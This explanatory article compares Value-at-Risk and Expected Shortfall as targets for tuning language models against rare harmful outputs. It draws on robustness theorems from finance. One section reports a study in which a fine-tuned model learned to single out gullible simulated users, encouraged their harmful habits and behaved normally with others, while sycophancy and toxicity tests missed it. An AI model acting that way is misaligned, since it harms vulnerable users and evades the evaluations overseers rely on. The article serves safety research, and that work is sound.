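# Expected Shortfall or Value-at-Risk as the target when tuning AI systems against rare harmful outputs

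## What the two measures are and why the choice between them matters

Value-at-Risk (VaR) and Expected Shortfall (ES) measure how bad the worst outcomes of an uncertain activity are. VaR at the 99% level is the loss that 99% of cases do not exceed. ES at the same level is the average loss over the remaining 1%. Both come from finance, where banks use them to work out how much capital to hold against losses. VaR entered banking regulation first, but according to *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026), ES has since replaced it as the official measure for minimum capital requirements.

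AI developers face a similar choice. A small share of a language model's answers do harm, for instance by explaining how to make a poison. To make such answers rarer or milder, a developer adjusts the model to reduce some measure of harm, and must choose which measure to use.

### Why the average is a poor target

Suppose the developer runs the model on a set of test prompts and passes each output to a judge, which may be a person or another model. The judge assigns a harm score, *L*, from 0 for a harmless output to 1 for the worst. A curt reply might get 0.1, and working instructions for making chlorine gas 1.0. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes two existing tools for graded scoring. Bloom measures how often and how severely a model shows a given behaviour across generated scenarios, and XGUARD grades the severity of unsafe responses. *Estimating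 Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) lists mistakes by language-model judges among its own sources of error, and warns that a misaligned model, if capable enough, could do harm that the judge fails to detect.

Rare disasters barely affect the average harm score, which is the obvious number to reduce. A failure that scores 1.0 and happens once in a million outputs adds 0.000001 to the average. If tuning made that failure ten times as common but lowered the scores of the rudest 1% of replies by 0.001, the average would still fall.

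Even rare failures are a concern once a model is in wide use. A one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day at a million queries a day, and about a thousand times a day at a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day in deployment. A test of 1,000 queries has roughly one chance in a thousand of turning up a one-in-a-million failure. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* gives the example of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, that looks useless after thousands of attempts in testing but works after a million in the real world. The developer therefore has reason to look for a number that describes the tail, or bad end, of the distribution.

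### Definitions

Both tail measures need a level, *p*, which sets where the tail begins. At *p* = 0.99 the tail is the worst 1% of cases, and 1−*p* is the tail fraction. VaR is the smallest score that at least a share *p* of cases do not exceed, in other words the *p*-quantile of the harm scores:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_p(L)=\min\{x : P(L\le x)\ge p\}$$

ES averages the quantiles from *p* upwards:

$$\mathrm{ES}_p(L)=\frac{1}{1-p}\int_p^1 \mathrm{VaR}_s(L)\,ds$$

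*Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2018) defines Value-at-Risk (VaR) at level *p* as the threshold where the worst 1 − *p* fraction of scores begins. It defines Expected Shortfall (ES) at level *p* as the integral of VaR at level *s*, as *s* runs from *p* to 1, divided by 1 − *p*. This is the average of the worst scores, from the threshold up to the maximum, so ES can never be lower than VaR at the same level.

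The most common other name for ES is Conditional Value-at-Risk, or CVaR, and Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, proved that the two are the same quantity. Kisiala (2015), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk*, also lists Average Value-at-Risk and Tail Conditional Expectation, but warns that some authors draw fine distinctions between them. Papers also differ in their conventions for sign and level. Acerbi and Tasche treat low values as losses and use the level to mean the tail fraction, so their 0.05 corresponds to *p* = 0.95. Papers on training language models usually work with rewards, where high is good, and average the lowest ones.

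There is another way to write ES, and it matters a good deal for tuning. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that

$$\mathrm{ES}_p(L)=\min_t\left[\,t+\frac{E\,(L-t)_+}{1-p}\,\right]$$

Here *E* is the average over all cases, and (*x*)₊ means *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise, so (*L*−*t*)₊ is the amount by which a score exceeds a trial threshold *t*. Raising *t* slightly increases the first term by the same amount. It also reduces the excess of every score above *t*, which lowers the second term in proportion to the share of scores above *t*. The two effects balance when that share equals the tail fraction, which happens when *t* equals VaR. The bracket then equals VaR plus the average excess within the tail, which is ES.

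The formula is practical because a developer does not have to find VaR first. The developer can adjust the model and *t* together, using ordinary averages over sampled outputs, and this also yields VaR. In many portfolio problems the joint minimisation is also convex, so any local minimum a search finds is also a global one. Neural networks lack this convexity in their parameters, but the formula still applies to them because it holds for the scores of any fixed model.

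### A worked example

If 95 of 100 outputs score 0 and the other five score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0, then VaR at *p* = 0.95 is 0, because 95% of the outputs score no more than 0. ES is the average of the worst five scores, 2.0 / 5 = 0.4.

The minimisation formula gives the same result. At *t* = 0 the average overshoot is 0.02, so the bracketed expression is 0 + 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. It is also 0.4 at *t* = 0.1, and rises to 0.42 at *t* = 0.2. Every *t* from 0 to 0.1 gives the minimum, and VaR is the smallest of these values, 0.

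If the developer improves the model so that the worst output scores 0.5 instead of 1.0, ES falls to 0.3 but VaR does not change. The table gives two more cases.

| Five highest scores (the other 95 are 0) | Average of all 100 | VaR at 0.95 | ES at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.050 | 0 | 1.0 |
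| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.4 |

VaR is 0 throughout, even when all five bad outputs are as harmful as the scale allows. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, call it a very serious shortcoming that VaR cannot distinguish a tail slightly worse than the threshold from an overwhelming one. ES has a milder version of the same problem because it averages harm over the tail. One output at 1.0 among lesser harms and five outputs at 0.4 give the same ES. A developer who thinks the single worst-case output is worse has to reflect that in the harm scores or choose a higher level. At *p* = 0.99, for example, ES is 1.0 in the first row and 0.4 in the last.

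When many scores tie at VaR, as the zeros do here, ES should count only enough of them to fill the tail. Rockafellar and Uryasev's general definition does this, as does the integral formula. ES is often described as the average of the scores at or beyond VaR, but with VaR at 0 that includes all 100 outputs and gives 0.02, the plain average. Using only scores strictly above VaR gives the right answer at *p* = 0.95 but fails at *p* = 0.94, where the tail holds the five bad outputs and one zero, so ES is 2.0 divided by 6, about 0.33. Safety evaluations routinely produce such ties because most outputs are harmless.

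VaR can also mislead a developer who checks different harms separately. Kisiala's example with two investments can be adapted to show this. Suppose 4% of prompts lead the model to leak private data, another 4% lead it to give dangerous medical advice, and the judge scores each such output 1 and every other output 0. At *p* = 0.95, each harm alone has a VaR of 0, because 96% of outputs are free of it. Together they affect 8% of outputs, so the combined VaR is 1, the worst possible score. ES is 0.8 for each harm alone and 1 for the two together, so checking each harm separately with ES would have revealed the risk. Acerbi and Tasche proved that, in general, the ES of a sum never exceeds the sum of the ES values.

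### Measuring a model and optimising one

The comparison of the two measures has so far held the model fixed, but tuning changes it. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains an existing model further on a set of good example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a reward model to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. Tuning also includes simpler methods. A developer may save a dozen versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and release the one with the best safety score, or may test several filters that block suspect outputs and keep the best one.

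Standard RLHF aims at the average reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse variant by Chaudhary and colleagues that aims at the average reward over the worst fraction of responses, which is ES in terms of reward. One reason to focus on bad responses is that ordinary RLHF may sample them only infrequently, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out. A model in training learns from the answers it produces, so infrequent sampling leaves few chances to correct the bad ones.

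What all these procedures have in common is that the developer picks the model *because* of its score. That makes a tail measure do a different job from the one it does in a report on a finished model. Suppose there are two candidates, each tested on 100 prompts:

- Candidate A gives six outputs that score 0.2 and 94 that score 0. At *p* = 0.95 its VaR and its ES are both 0.2.
- Candidate B gives five outputs that score 1.0 and 95 that score 0. Its VaR is 0 and its ES is 1.0.

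B's VaR of 0 is correct but not very informative, and a developer who chooses by VaR will release B, which is much more harmful than A. Choosing by ES or by the plain average would lead to A instead. With only two candidates, the developer would probably notice the problem. But a training run compares an enormous number of possible models, and if some of them score well because their harm falls where VaR does not register it, a strong enough search will tend to find them.

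The older literature on risk measures mostly ignored how the choice of measure changes the positions people hold. Embrechts and colleagues recount that earlier work compared how VaR and ES respond to data errors when both apply to the same financial position, and that one influential comparison, by Cont and colleagues in 2010, favoured VaR. They object that nobody holds the same position under both rules. Once a regulator picks a measure, banks arrange their portfolios to do well on it, so the measure has to be judged together with the portfolios it produces. They treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. The two measures can then be compared by how much worse each gets when it becomes a target. Embrechts and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of problems, optimising against VaR is not robust to small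 errors in the model of the world, while optimising against ES generally is.

The distinction also matters when reading AI research. Jones and colleagues, for example, forecast extreme quantiles of query risk, the probability that a given prompt draws a harmful output when someone samples it repeatedly. Those quantiles are VaR under another name. They may work well as forecasts about a finished model, and an objection to VaR as a training target does not apply to them.

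### The question for AI tuning

A developer computes a tuned model's risk on the evaluation distribution, the mix of prompts in the test. Users are exposed to its risk on the deployment distribution, the mix of prompts in real use. Following Embrechts and colleagues, we can call the first the perceived risk and the second the actual risk. The question is whether tuning a model to a low ES keeps its actual risk close to its perceived risk more reliably than tuning it to a low VaR. The result from finance suggests that it does, but AI evaluation differs from finance in three ways that could weaken this conclusion.

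With 1,000 test prompts and *p* = 0.99, the tail consists of ten outputs, so a single score of 1.0 in place of 0 can move ES by as much as 0.1. If the rarest and worst harms don't appear in the sample, neither measure computed from it can reflect them.

Evaluation data also differ from deployment data because people use a released model differently from the way testers did. Jones and colleagues treat this as a cause of missed failures separate from the difference in scale. They note that data from a beta test can correct part of it, but not changes in use over time.

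Finally, some people write prompts to make the model fail. A financial loss model can be wrong by accident, but an attacker studies the tuned model and sends it the prompts on which it does worst. The deployment distribution then depends on the tuning, and there is no reason to expect it to be close to the evaluation distribution. The guarantee in the financial result applies only when the two are close.

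## Why a model optimised for Value-at-Risk can fail when the data are slightly wrong

The guarantee comes from a theorem about investors that Embrechts and colleagues published in *Operations Research* in 2022. An investor never knows the true distribution of losses, so she estimates it and picks the position with the lowest risk under her estimate. Her actual losses come from the true distribution. Because no estimate is exact, she needs a small error in the estimate to cause only a small error in the risk. VaR can fail this requirement when she chooses her position by minimising it. For a position that stays fixed, VaR is less sensitive to outliers than ES, as *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) confirms.

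### The investor's problem

Let *X* stand for everything uncertain, such as prices or insurance claims. The investor chooses a function *g* that assigns a loss *g*(*x*) to each outcome *x*, and she solves

$$\min_g\ \rho(g(X))\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\le g\le w,\qquad E[\gamma(X)\,g(X)]\ge x_0$$

Here *ρ* is the risk measure, either VaR or ES at some level *p*. The functions *v* and *w* are the smallest and largest losses she may take in each outcome. The last condition is her budget. It requires a minimum amount of loss because the market pays her *γ*(*x*) for each unit of loss she agrees to bear in outcome *x*, and she needs to earn at least *x*₀ in total. Without the budget, she would choose the smallest loss in every outcome.

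Suppose a homeowner faces random damage *X* and buys an insurance policy that pays *f*(*X*), leaving her with the loss *g*(*X*) = *X* − *f*(*X*). The insurer charges a fixed multiple of the expected payout. If she can't afford full cover, she must choose which losses to keep.

Now let *Z* be the truth that *X* only approximates, and let *g*<sub>X</sub> be a best choice under *X*. The perceived risk is *ρ*(*g*<sub>X</sub>(*X*)) and the actual risk is *ρ*(*g*<sub>X</sub>(*Z*)). Embrechts and colleagues call *ρ* robust against optimisation at *X* if at least one best choice *g*<sub>X</sub> exists for which

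$$\rho(g_X(Z))\to\rho(g_X(X))\quad\text{as}\quad Z\to X$$

Requiring only one such choice is lenient, so a failure is more informative. Definitions of "close" here range from the strictest, where no single outcome differs by more than a tiny amount, to the loosest, where only the two distributions have to converge.

The definition compares the same position under two distributions. It doesn't test whether someone who knew *Z* would have chosen a different position. A position with the same loss in every outcome passes automatically, even if a better one was available. This is the right comparison for a bank's capital, because the regulator wants to know whether the reserve will cover the losses of the position the bank holds. A developer about to release a model has much the same concern.

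### Why VaR fails

By Theorem 1, VaR is not robust against optimisation at any level *p* between 0 and 1, under any of these definitions of "close". The theorem requires only mild conditions. *X* must have a continuous distribution without gaps, and the prices *γ* must be bounded above. The lowest VaR the investor can reach must also lie above the highest value of the floor *v* and below the VaR of taking the maximum loss *w* everywhere. This last condition rules out problems where the budget makes no difference.

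The proof works by showing what any VaR-optimal position has to look like.

1. The position earns exactly *x*₀ and no more. If it earned more, the investor could shave a little off her losses everywhere and lower VaR.
2. Take the worst cases, with total probability 1−*p*, and call them *A*. VaR is the largest loss outside *A*, so raising the losses inside *A* to the maximum leaves VaR where it was. It would also bring in extra income, and an optimal position has no room for extra income. The losses in *A* must therefore already be at the maximum *w*.
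3. There is a gap between VaR and the losses in *A*. Suppose instead that some cases in *A* had losses only just above VaR. The investor could lower those losses to VaR, giving up almost no income, and raise the losses to *w* in an equally likely set of cases outside *A*. VaR would not rise, but income would, which is again impossible. So the quantile function of the losses jumps at *p*.
4. Take every outcome within a tiny distance *ε* of *A* and move it to the nearest point of *A*. No outcome has moved by more than *ε*, but *A* now has a probability greater than 1−*p*. The worst cases no longer fit in the part of the distribution that VaR leaves out, and VaR lands on the upper side of the jump.

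The jump stays the same size however small *ε* is. Wang (2021), in *Goodhart's Law and Risk Optimization*, called optimising VaR "too greedy" because it puts as much loss as possible into the tail and relies on the model having the tail's probability exactly right.

When the floor is zero and the investor can keep at most the whole original loss, her optimal position is to keep the full loss in a set of cases with probability exactly 1−*p* and cap it at a low value *q* everywhere else, so VaR equals *q*. She keeps the full loss in the cases where bearing it earns the most.

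### Why ES generally does not

Theorem 2 covers a family of convex risk measures that includes ES. It shows that ES is robust against optimisation, even on the loosest reading of "close", if the bounds *v* and *w* stay finite and are continuous almost everywhere, prices vary continuously with the outcome and have a continuous density of their own, and the investor can meet the budget. Corollary 1 extends this to losses without a ceiling, provided *v* and *w* grow no faster than some power *q* of the size of *X*. This requires a stricter reading of closeness, in which the average of the *q*-th power of the error must go to zero.

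The proof uses the minimisation formula for ES from the previous section. With the threshold *t* held at its best value, minimising ES is the same as minimising the average excess over *t*. The solution to that simpler problem can jump only at outcomes with total probability zero. When *Z* approaches *X*, the losses under *Z* therefore approach the losses under *X* almost everywhere, and so does their average.

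An investor who optimises ES can still concentrate her losses. In the insurance-like case above, Proposition 4 gives an ES-optimal position of nearly the same form as the VaR-optimal one, in which she keeps the full loss where the price *γ* exceeds some threshold and caps it elsewhere. Unlike VaR, ES includes the large losses in its average, so if their probability turns out slightly higher than she thought, ES rises slightly.

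Under ES, concentrating losses is worthwhile only if some outcome pays more than 1/(1−*p*) times the average price, which is 100 times the average at *p* = 0.99. If no outcome pays that much, spreading the losses evenly is optimal.

The growth conditions matter when losses are so heavy-tailed that their mean is infinite. Embrechts and colleagues warn that minimising ES from historical data may then be as problematic as minimising VaR, and they note that infinite-mean models occur in operational risk at banks and the economics of climate change. Harm scores between 0 and 1 avoid this problem because their mean is always finite. A developer who scored harm in money or lives would have to argue that the mean is finite.

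Embrechts and colleagues also proved that expected loss is robust against optimisation under similar conditions, so robustness is a reason to prefer ES to VaR but not to expected loss. The case for ES over expected loss is still that rare disasters barely affect expected loss.

### How large the error can be

Simulations by Embrechts and colleagues suggest that the effect is large enough to matter, which a theorem about limits does not establish by itself. The losses followed an exponential distribution, whose parameter *θ* is one divided by the mean, and the investor believed that *θ* = 1. She could keep any share of each loss, from none to all, and larger losses paid more per unit (*γ*(*x*) = *x*). She minimised either VaR at 0.99 or ES at 0.975.

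To minimise VaR, she caps losses at 0.772 but bears in full any loss above 4.605, the level that 1% of losses exceed. To minimise ES, she caps practically all losses at 1.146. She can set a lower cap under VaR because she leaves the largest 1% of losses uncapped.

If the true *θ* is 0.999, an error of 0.1%, the share of losses above 4.605 rises from 1% to about 1.005%. VaR rises from 0.7720 to 4.6098, an increase of almost 500%, and the investor has exactly the VaR she would have had without optimising.

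The ES of the ES-optimised position stayed between 1.146 and 1.152 for every *θ* from 0.1 to 1.5, compared with 4.689 for the unoptimised loss. It was this stable because the losses were capped. As long as at least 2.5% of losses reach the cap, the average of the worst 2.5% equals the cap, however the other losses are distributed.

VaR jumps only if true losses are larger than the investor believes. Collecting more data does not prevent this, because her estimate understates losses about half the time, however large the sample, and each such error produces the full jump. Embrechts and colleagues tested this by having the investor estimate *θ* from samples of up to 200 losses, with 10,000 repetitions for each sample size. With more data, the mean squared gap between perceived and actual risk shrank for ES but not for VaR. The same pattern appeared with the heavier-tailed Pareto distribution.

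### Banks and Goodhart's law

Bank regulators had reached a similar view before the theorem appeared. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, introduced its first capital rules for market risk in 1996 and came to rely on VaR at 99% for banks that used their own models. In January 2016, after the losses of the 2007–09 financial crisis, it published a revised framework that replaced VaR with ES at 97.5%. Its *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) explains that the Committee made the change because VaR left out losses with a probability below 1%, which created "perverse incentives" to hold positions that looked safe in normal conditions but carried large tail risks.

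Lowering the level from 99% to 97.5% was meant to keep the two measures roughly the same size. For an exponential loss with mean 1, for example, VaR at 99% is 4.61 and ES at 97.5% is 4.69. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the chapter of the current standard that covers banks using their own risk models, still requires the 97.5% level.

National laws have followed slowly. The European Union's version was due to apply in full from January 2027, but in June 2026 the European Commission announced a three-year delay, according to Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026). The Commission raised no objection to ES, but wanted to see what the United States and Britain would do so that European banks would not be at a disadvantage. Insurance rules are more mixed. Wang lists the European Union's Solvency II as using VaR and the Swiss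 Solvency Test as using ES.

Wang also gives two real examples from the crisis of positions like the VaR optimum. The Swiss bank UBS's risk-management system treated top-rated bundles of loans as essentially riskless, even though they paid a premium, and the bank increased its investment in them more than tenfold from February 2006 to September 2007. The insurer AIG sold protection against losses on the safest layers of similar bundles. In August 2007, the head of the unit responsible said it was hard to see a realistic scenario in which it would lose a dollar. Both firms collected steady income by taking on the risk of a large loss that they thought very unlikely. A VaR target may not have caused these positions, since both firms had other reasons to want the income.

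The theorems make Goodhart's law more precise for risk measures. Embrechts and colleagues write that all risk measures get worse when they become regulatory targets, but that "some risk measures, VaR in particular, are much worse than the others".

### The same problem for a language model

To apply the result to AI tuning, let *x* be a prompt and *g*(*x*) the harm score of the tuned model's answer to it. The floor is 0, the ceiling is 1, and a helpfulness requirement replaces the budget. A model that refuses everything scores 0 for harm but is useless, while one that answers questions about medicines, chemicals or computer security will sometimes help someone who intends harm. Suppose the developer finds that no sufficiently helpful model has an average harm score below 0.02. For now, assume that every prompt contributes to this minimum at the same rate.

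A developer who minimises VaR at *p* = 0.99 should give up on 1% of prompts entirely and let the model score 1 on them. Those prompts contribute 0.01 to the average, so the other 99% need to contribute only another 0.01. Each of the others then scores 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, which is also the VaR.

A developer who minimises ES should aim for 0.02 on every prompt. ES can't be lower than the average, which can't be lower than 0.02, and an even spread reaches that limit.

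Now suppose that the kind of prompt the VaR-tuned model fails on made up 1.0% of the evaluation but makes up 1.1% of real traffic.

| Model | Prompts scoring 1 | Average score | VaR at 0.99 | ES at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR-tuned, in evaluation | 1.0% | 0.0200 | 0.0101 | 1 |
| VaR-tuned, in deployment | 1.1% | 0.0210 | 1 | 1 |
| ES-tuned, in evaluation | none | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
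| ES-tuned, in deployment | none | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |

In evaluation, the VaR-tuned model looks about twice as safe as the other, but in deployment its VaR is the worst possible. The average column shows that users are only slightly worse off than the evaluation implied, because the model was already giving the worst possible answer to one prompt in a hundred. The shift in traffic made that harm visible in the VaR but added little new harm. The main lesson for a developer is that a low VaR is very weak evidence of safety when the model was tuned to have one.

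The developer could instead set a limit on VaR and make the model as helpful as possible within it. In 2021, Wang listed the use of risk measures as constraints among the open questions. In this example, the outcome is the same. If VaR may not exceed 0.0101 and allowing more harm makes the model more helpful, the most helpful model scores 1 on 1% of prompts and 0.0101 on the rest. A limit of 0.02 on ES leads to the even spread.

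Tolerating harm adds more helpfulness on some prompts than on others, and when the differences are extreme, an ES-tuned model also concentrates harm. Suppose that tolerating harm on a certain 0.5% of prompts, perhaps experts' questions about toxicology, adds 150 times as much helpfulness as it does on the average prompt. The developer can then meet the requirement with a score of about 0.027 on those prompts and 0 on all others, for an ES of about 0.013. If those prompts make up 0.6% of real traffic, ES rises to 0.016. This error is noticeable but proportional to the error in the data.

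ES changes at most in proportion to an error in the data, but the change can still be large. Embrechts and colleagues describe robustness against optimisation as a necessary condition for a good target, but generally not a sufficient one, because it doesn't measure how strongly the risk responds to an error. With scores between 0 and 1, a shift in a share *δ* of traffic can change ES by as much as *δ*/(1−*p*). At *p* = 0.99, a shift in 0.1% of traffic can move ES by 0.1, and at *p* = 0.9999, a shift in 0.01% can move it from 0 to 1. A developer who chooses a very high level to catch very rare harms therefore gets a measure that is continuous in theory but can change nearly as abruptly as VaR in practice.

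### Whether the conditions hold for AI

The example assumed that reducing harm always reduces helpfulness, which is doubtful for some harms. Insulting people or revealing private data adds little to a model's helpfulness, and tuning may remove such behaviour with almost no loss. In that case the lowest possible VaR is 0, and Theorem 1 no longer applies. VaR is then robust in the formal sense, because a harmless model is among the optimal ones. But every model that does harm on up to 1% of prompts is also optimal, so a developer who looks only at VaR has no reason to prefer the harmless one. This is the same failure as in the previous section's worked example, and it is probably more common than the one in the theorem.

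The trade-off is more plausible for knowledge with both good and bad uses. A worried parent or a poisoner may ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and a model that refuses the poisoner will sometimes refuse the parent.

The theorem assumes that accepting a loss in one outcome makes it possible to reduce losses in others, which is a more specific condition than a trade-off. In finance, the money earned by bearing a loss in one outcome pays for safety in another. A VaR-tuned model makes the same exchange when it answers 1% of prompts recklessly so that it can be more cautious with the rest. This works if the developer measures helpfulness as an average over all prompts. If the developer instead requires a minimum level of helpfulness for each type of prompt, answering questions about poisons recklessly no longer lets the model be more cautious about medicines, and sacrificing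 some prompts does much less to improve VaR. Separate minimums are therefore a partial defence for a developer who has to use VaR, but they don't protect against sacrifices within a single type.

A neural network may not be able to behave so differently on neighbouring prompts. The investor in the theorem may choose almost any function, including one that jumps, whereas a network computes a continuous function of its internal representation of the prompt. Embrechts and colleagues considered this kind of restriction. If the investor may choose only continuous functions and one of them is optimal, VaR can pass the formal test, but the search still moves towards functions that closely approximate the jump, and stability stays weak.

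Even without a jump, a steep rise in the score can make VaR very sensitive to small errors in the data. If the prompts are ordered from least to most harmful and the score climbs continuously from about 0.01 to 1 between the 99.0th and the 99.1st percentile, each additional 0.01% of traffic that moves into the bad region raises VaR by about 0.1. An additional 0.1% takes it to 1. The developer would need to know the share of bad prompts to within a few thousandths of a percentage point for the perceived VaR to mean much. Embrechts and colleagues did find one special setting in which VaR becomes robust if the investor minimises its worst value over all distributions near the estimate, but the optimal position still has a jump.

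Fine-tuned networks can draw boundaries about this sharp. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting the users talked to the model as they would to a therapist. Some rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use, and the others rewarded sound advice. The simulation described the two groups differently, for instance as gullible and dependent on the chatbot or as independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from these descriptions, encouraged their harmful habits and behaved normally with everyone else.

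A model that does serious harm to 2% of users and almost none to the rest could have a very low VaR at *p* = 0.95. Its harm is distributed much like that of the model that minimises VaR.

The experiment also bears on whether training would find such a solution. Williams and colleagues began with a model that already had safety training, and their method discovered new behaviour only through random sampling. When all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, such answers still appeared within a few rounds of training. But the ratings directly rewarded the model for harming those users, and the objective did not include VaR. A VaR target only removes the penalty for harm in the tail, so the push towards harm has to come from elsewhere, most likely from the reward for helpfulness. That push exists if the judge of helpfulness scores complying with a dangerous request above refusing it. If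 the judge marks such compliance down, training under VaR may leave the model's behaviour on the worst prompts roughly as it was.

How strongly the developer optimises for VaR also matters. A developer who picks the best of a dozen checkpoints by VaR is unlikely to find one with exactly 1% of prompts beyond the threshold, but may by chance pick one whose failures lie there. Reinforcement learning can get much closer to the optimum because it adjusts the model over many rounds. Williams and colleagues expected stronger methods to make the manipulation more effective. In their experiments, tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language often rated the manipulative models no worse than the originals. Mixing safety data into the training improved the test results but did little to reduce the manipulation.

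## Choosing what to score and over what to take the tail

The tuning examples so far gave every prompt a graded harm score. In many safety evaluations, the judge instead marks each output as harmful or harmless, and the developer learns only the harm rate *h*, the share of outputs marked harmful. VaR and ES then both depend on *h* alone, so the choice between them matters much less than it does for an investor.

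### Yes/no marks

If a harmful output scores 1 and any other output scores 0, VaR is 0 when the share of outputs that are harmful, *h*, is at most 1−*p*, and 1 otherwise. ES is the fraction of the tail that harmful outputs fill, which is *h*/(1−*p*) when *h* is at most 1−*p*, and 1 otherwise.

$$\mathrm{VaR}_p=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } h\le 1-p\\ 1 & \text{if } h>1-p\end{cases}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{ES}_p=\min\left(1,\ \frac{h}{1-p}\right)$$

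VaR is thus a pass/fail limit on the harm rate, and ES is the harm rate rescaled and capped at 1. At *p* = 0.99, a model with a harm rate of 0.5% has a VaR of 0 and an ES of 0.5. Both measures are 1 at a harm rate of 2% and at 40%.

A developer who tunes on yes/no marks gains little from either measure. While *h* is below 1−*p*, lowering ES is the same as lowering the average, and the worst failures get no extra weight because the marks don't distinguish them from the others. While *h* is above 1−*p*, an improvement from 40% to 2% changes neither measure. VaR also stays the same when the rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. The harm rate has none of these problems, so a developer with only yes/no marks may as well use it.

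Yes/no marks often begin as graded scores. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, for instance, counts an output as harmful if the judge scores it at least 0.75 on a five-step scale. A developer who keeps the graded scores has a real choice between VaR and ES. So does one who uses yes/no marks but samples many outputs per prompt, because query risk is a graded number. One prompt may never draw a harmful output, another may draw one once in 10,000 attempts, and a third may draw one every time.

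### Two models with the same harm rate

Suppose models A and B both give a harmful output in one of every 10,000 responses on the same traffic. A's failures are spread evenly, so every prompt has a query risk of 0.0001. B always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never fails on the rest. The table shows the two measures at *p* = 0.999 for three choices of what the tail contains.

| Tail taken over | VaR of A | VaR of B | ES of A | ES of B |
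|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs together | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prompts, scored by query risk | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Outputs within each prompt, then averaged over prompts | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

When all outputs are pooled, the models are indistinguishable. If the tail is taken over prompts, a developer using VaR picks B, because more than 99.9% of its prompts have a query risk of 0. A developer using ES picks A, because B's bad prompts fill a tenth of the tail and each has a query risk of 1. If the tail is taken within each prompt, both choices reverse. A's harmful outputs fill a tenth of each prompt's tail, so its ES is 0.1 on every prompt. B's ES is 1 on its few bad prompts and 0 on the rest, which averages to 0.0001.

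Which model is safer depends on who might be harmed and how. Someone who wants a harmful answer from A can repeat any suitable prompt and has about a 63% chance of success within 10,000 attempts, so a limit on the number of attempts would stop most people. Someone who wants one from B needs only a single prompt that works and can share it with others, but a developer who learns of it can block it. A tail over prompts therefore seems the better choice for deliberate misuse. But it gives very little weight to accidental harm from A, whose users can get a harmful answer to any question, however ordinary.

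The choice of unit also affects how much the theorem of Embrechts and colleagues matters. A developer doesn't know the true mix of prompts, but can learn how the model answers a given prompt by sampling it repeatedly. If the developer takes the tail within each prompt and averages the results over prompts, shifting a share *δ* of traffic to other prompts moves the average by at most *δ*, much less than the *δ*/(1−*p*) possible for ES with its tail over prompts. This makes even VaR stable against a change in traffic. However, a rare prompt that always produces harmful output, like B's, gets no more weight than in the plain average. VaR within a prompt can also still jump if the developer changes the sampling settings after tuning, for example to make the outputs more varied.

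Real models combine the two patterns. *Estimating Tail Risks* put 313 harmful requests to five open models, without any jailbreaks. When Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.0% of the requests drew a harmful answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, 27.1% drew at least one. More sampling also changed how the models ranked. A Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request.

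Even "one prompt" needs a definition. The same experimenters had another model reword the requests without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4 had a query risk of about one in a million when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but one of 25 rewordings raised it to 0.19. That rewording falls deep in the tail if a developer treats each wording as a separate prompt. Averaging over all the wordings instead gives the request a risk of about 0.007, if the other wordings are harmless.

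### Units in published work

Papers that use the same name for a measure can take the tail over different things. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* takes ES within each prompt and then averages over prompts, the version that makes B look a thousand times safer than A. It describes the earlier method in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) as doing this too. But the formulas in that earlier paper rank all the responses in a training batch together, which would make A and B equal.

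Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, compared eleven models by ES at the 0.95 level on 901 socially sensitive prompts. They took one response per prompt, so their tail also mixes prompts and outputs, and they note that the study doesn't address randomness in the responses. A prompt that produces a seriously harmful response one time in twenty will usually look harmless in such a test.

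In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) generate several candidate answers to each prompt, filter them, and score the prompt by the worst human rating among the remaining answers. Their distribution covers prompts, outputs and the variation in human ratings, so a high score in the tail can come from a bad answer or an unusually strict rating. Jones and colleagues forecast only query risk, taking the tail over prompts.

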